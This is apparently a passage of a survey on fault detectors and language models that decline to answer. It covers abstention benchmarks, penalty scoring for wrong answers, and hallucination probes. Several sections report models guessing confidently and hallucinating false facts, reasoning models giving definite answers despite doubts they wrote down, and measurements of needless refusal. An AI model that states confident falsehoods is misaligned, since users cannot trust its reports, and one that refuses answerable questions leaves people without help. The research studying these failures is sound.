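| Running total of deviations | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

The detector with the highest AUROC was also the slowest to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal step, so its scores after a fault often stayed below the threshold even when they were higher than normal. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

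A detector can also have a short delay without separating the steps after a fault from normal ones. For a fault that altered the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine, the running total was the fastest detector, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 47.0%, no better than chance. The table's delays use thresholds set in advance from normal data, while its false-flag rates use thresholds chosen afterwards to catch 95% of the steps after a fault, so the two don't describe the same operating point.

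The benchmark counts every step after a fault as one to flag, whether or not the fault affects the landing. For five of the nine faults, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the episode had ended, so the fault could not have affected the landing. Results for these five faults measure how well a detector notices a change, but not whether it can tell harmful faults from harmless ones.

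## Language models that can decline to answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes its answer as text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It can therefore write "I don't know" to withhold a prediction, without needing a separate monitor. Declining is a form of flagging, so the two constant detectors correspond to a model that always answers and one that always declines.

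### Selective question answering

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on questions from a dataset called SQuAD to answer by picking a phrase from a passage. Half the test questions were new ones from SQuAD, and half came from another dataset, such as one about news articles. The system could decline any question, and the aim was to answer as many as possible while getting at least 80% of its answers right.

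The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of those in five other datasets. Declining every question from the other datasets would therefore have rejected many right answers. But relying on softmax confidence accepted too many wrong ones. When the top softmax probability was 60%, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere, so a threshold low enough to keep the sound SQuAD answers also accepted many wrong answers to the other questions.

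When the system used softmax confidence to decide which questions to answer, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. After training on SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in the test, the classifier raised the share of questions answered to 56%. A perfect ranking would have raised it to 75%. The classifier had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source, so the main problem was that the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets.

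### An unknown training distribution

Kamath and colleagues knew which questions were unfamiliar because they had chosen the question-answering data. Today's developers train on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, and mostly don't disclose what it contains, so outsiders can rarely check whether a test question, or one much like it, was in the training data. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) warn that this problem affects their own test of unanswerable questions. One of their sources also supplied training examples for two of the model families they tested.

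Even if the training data were public, familiarity would be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as an example. A question about someone's birthday is ordinary, but no pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learnt. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the error rate on such facts after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Unusual questions can cause errors too, and their examples include whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

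The practical choice is therefore the model-based definition of failure, which puts the questions that the model answers correctly on the trusted side.

Another option is to invent questions that have no true answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up microbe names and told them they could answer "NA" for unknown species. The models supplied false information in 34% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small model, to 92%. A model that always answered "NA" would score 0%, so GPT-5-nano's result is impressive only if it also answers questions about real microbes.

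### A penalty for wrong answers

Most tests of language models favour the model that always answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to each question, along with this scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ 0 & \text{for declining} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

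If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $c$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper). An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

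A model that always declines scores zero whatever the threshold $t$. A model that always answers has an average score of $(a-t)/(1-t)$, where $a$ is its accuracy, so it scores higher than one that always declines only if $a$ exceeds $t$. Choosing when to decline is useful only if it gives a model a higher score than both.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models came close to the two constant policies, o4-mini to always answering and GPT-5-mini, much less closely, to always declining. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a right answer added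 one point, a wrong answer subtracted one and declining scored zero, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. Both would do worse than a model that declined everything.

These figures don't show how many of the declined questions GPT-5-mini could have answered correctly. But Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with an instruction to always make a best guess, and GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right. If that 21.8% includes all the questions it got right in the first run (16.0%), the model had declined about 73% of the questions it would have got wrong and 27% of those it would have got right. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives about 3% and 0%, so it almost always answered.

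The researchers also tested a simple way to make four larger models decline more often. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The share of wrong answers is the difference between the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1. The last two columns of the table therefore give the agreement check's detection rate and false-flag rate to within a few percentage points.

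| Model | Right without check | Wrong without check | Wrong answers withheld by check | Right answers withheld by check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 8% |

The check withheld a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones for every model, but it can't catch an error that a model makes twice. It was least effective for Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because that model had already declined a third of the questions on its own. The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. It improved every model's score when each wrong answer carried a one-point penalty.

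Stating the penalty in the question also helped. At a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 the scoring rule raised its average score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check despite being told the rule, so each would have done better by declining every question.

A model that scores well under a stated rule may not do as well in everyday use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold, so a model has to estimate how harmful a mistake would be. Their three categories also don't cover hedged answers such as "probably 1987, but check", which may be more useful than a firm answer or a refusal.

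### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench focuses on questions that nobody could answer definitively. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 such questions, and tested 20 models. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or recent events, or leave out essential information. The researchers made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. A response counts as declining if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question.

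On average across the datasets, the models declined between 43% and 71% of the unanswerable questions. Size made little difference. The smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) declined 66%, and the largest (405 billion) declined 68%.

Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made two models more accurate but worse at declining. Their rate of declining fell from 71% to 43% for a model based on Qwen 2.5 and from 66% to 46% for one based on Llama 3.3. Their written reasoning often included doubts about the question, but the final answer was still definite. A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), also found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures may not apply to newer models.

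The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so it can expose a model that always declines. Kirichenko and colleagues measure needless refusals by precision, the share of declined questions that were unanswerable. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, and they conclude that models rarely decline too much.

High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-flag rate, because precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose a model declines 70% of the unanswerable questions with a precision of 95%. If half the questions are unanswerable, it needlessly declines about 4% of the answerable ones. If 90% are unanswerable, it needlessly declines about a third of the answerable ones. Precision is more informative for the altered maths and science problems, since the researchers kept the original version of each. For the other datasets, a tester would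 have to calculate the false-flag rate from the public labels.

A question can also have an answer that the model would get wrong. If the model declines such a question, the benchmark counts a needless refusal, but the refusal is right under the model-based definition. Kamath and colleagues found that recognizing unanswerable questions and avoiding errors require different abilities. Training their model on unanswerable questions hardly improved its ability to avoid its own errors, and their error-predicting classifier scored only 54% at finding unanswerable questions, compared with 49% for a constant rule.

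The measurements depend on another language model to classify each response as declining or not. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. However, its instructions include the label for whether the tested model should decline, which could bias the classifications towards that label and inflate both precision and the rate of correct refusals.

### Thresholds and detectors on new topics

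Developers can also add a separate monitor to a language model. Some monitors compare a confidence score to a threshold. Others use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether an answer contains a hallucination (a plausible falsehood). Both kinds usually need examples with known answers, and recent studies have tested how they perform when users ask about topics those examples don't cover.

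A threshold applied to new data can lead a system to make the same decision on every question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro, and applied them to another, ARC Challenge. With the Qwen and Gemma models, the system declined every question, so someone who looked only for wrong answers would find none. The same thing happened between two collections of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, even after the researchers tried to adapt the threshold with examples from the new collection.

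*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) transfers a confidence model in the other direction, from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, and notes that conformal-style guarantees do not hold after such a transfer. It adds that conformal methods for abstention limit the generalised risk, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly, rather than the selective risk.

Probes can lose their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both advanced detectors and simple probes performed close to chance outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. The study suggests that the detectors had learnt cues specific to one dataset or task, much as image detectors learn to recognise where a photograph came from.

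Other results are more encouraging. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a probe that combined information from all of a network's layers, and it did better on new domains than single-layer probes. A user would still need to know how many sound answers it flags.

Detectors seem to transfer more easily between models than between topics. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text also worked on text from other models. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on mathematical answers from a single model. The detector worked well on mathematical answers from several other models, though less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its results on computer code led the researchers to call for more varied training data.

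Confidence predictors have a similar limitation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its predictors did not consistently improve calibration when transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match how often answers are right. A badly calibrated score can still rank answers well within one subject, but a single threshold can fail when subjects are mixed, as Kamath and colleagues' experiment shows.

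A different approach avoids training on labelled hallucinations. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat each next word as a class and adapt OOD detectors from image classification to language models. Their detectors need only one answer per question and were accurate on reasoning tasks, where earlier hallucination detectors had been less effective than on factual questions. Without labelled training examples, such a detector can't learn cues specific to one labelled dataset. However, an operator still has to choose a threshold, and one that suits mathematics may flag far too many answers about history.
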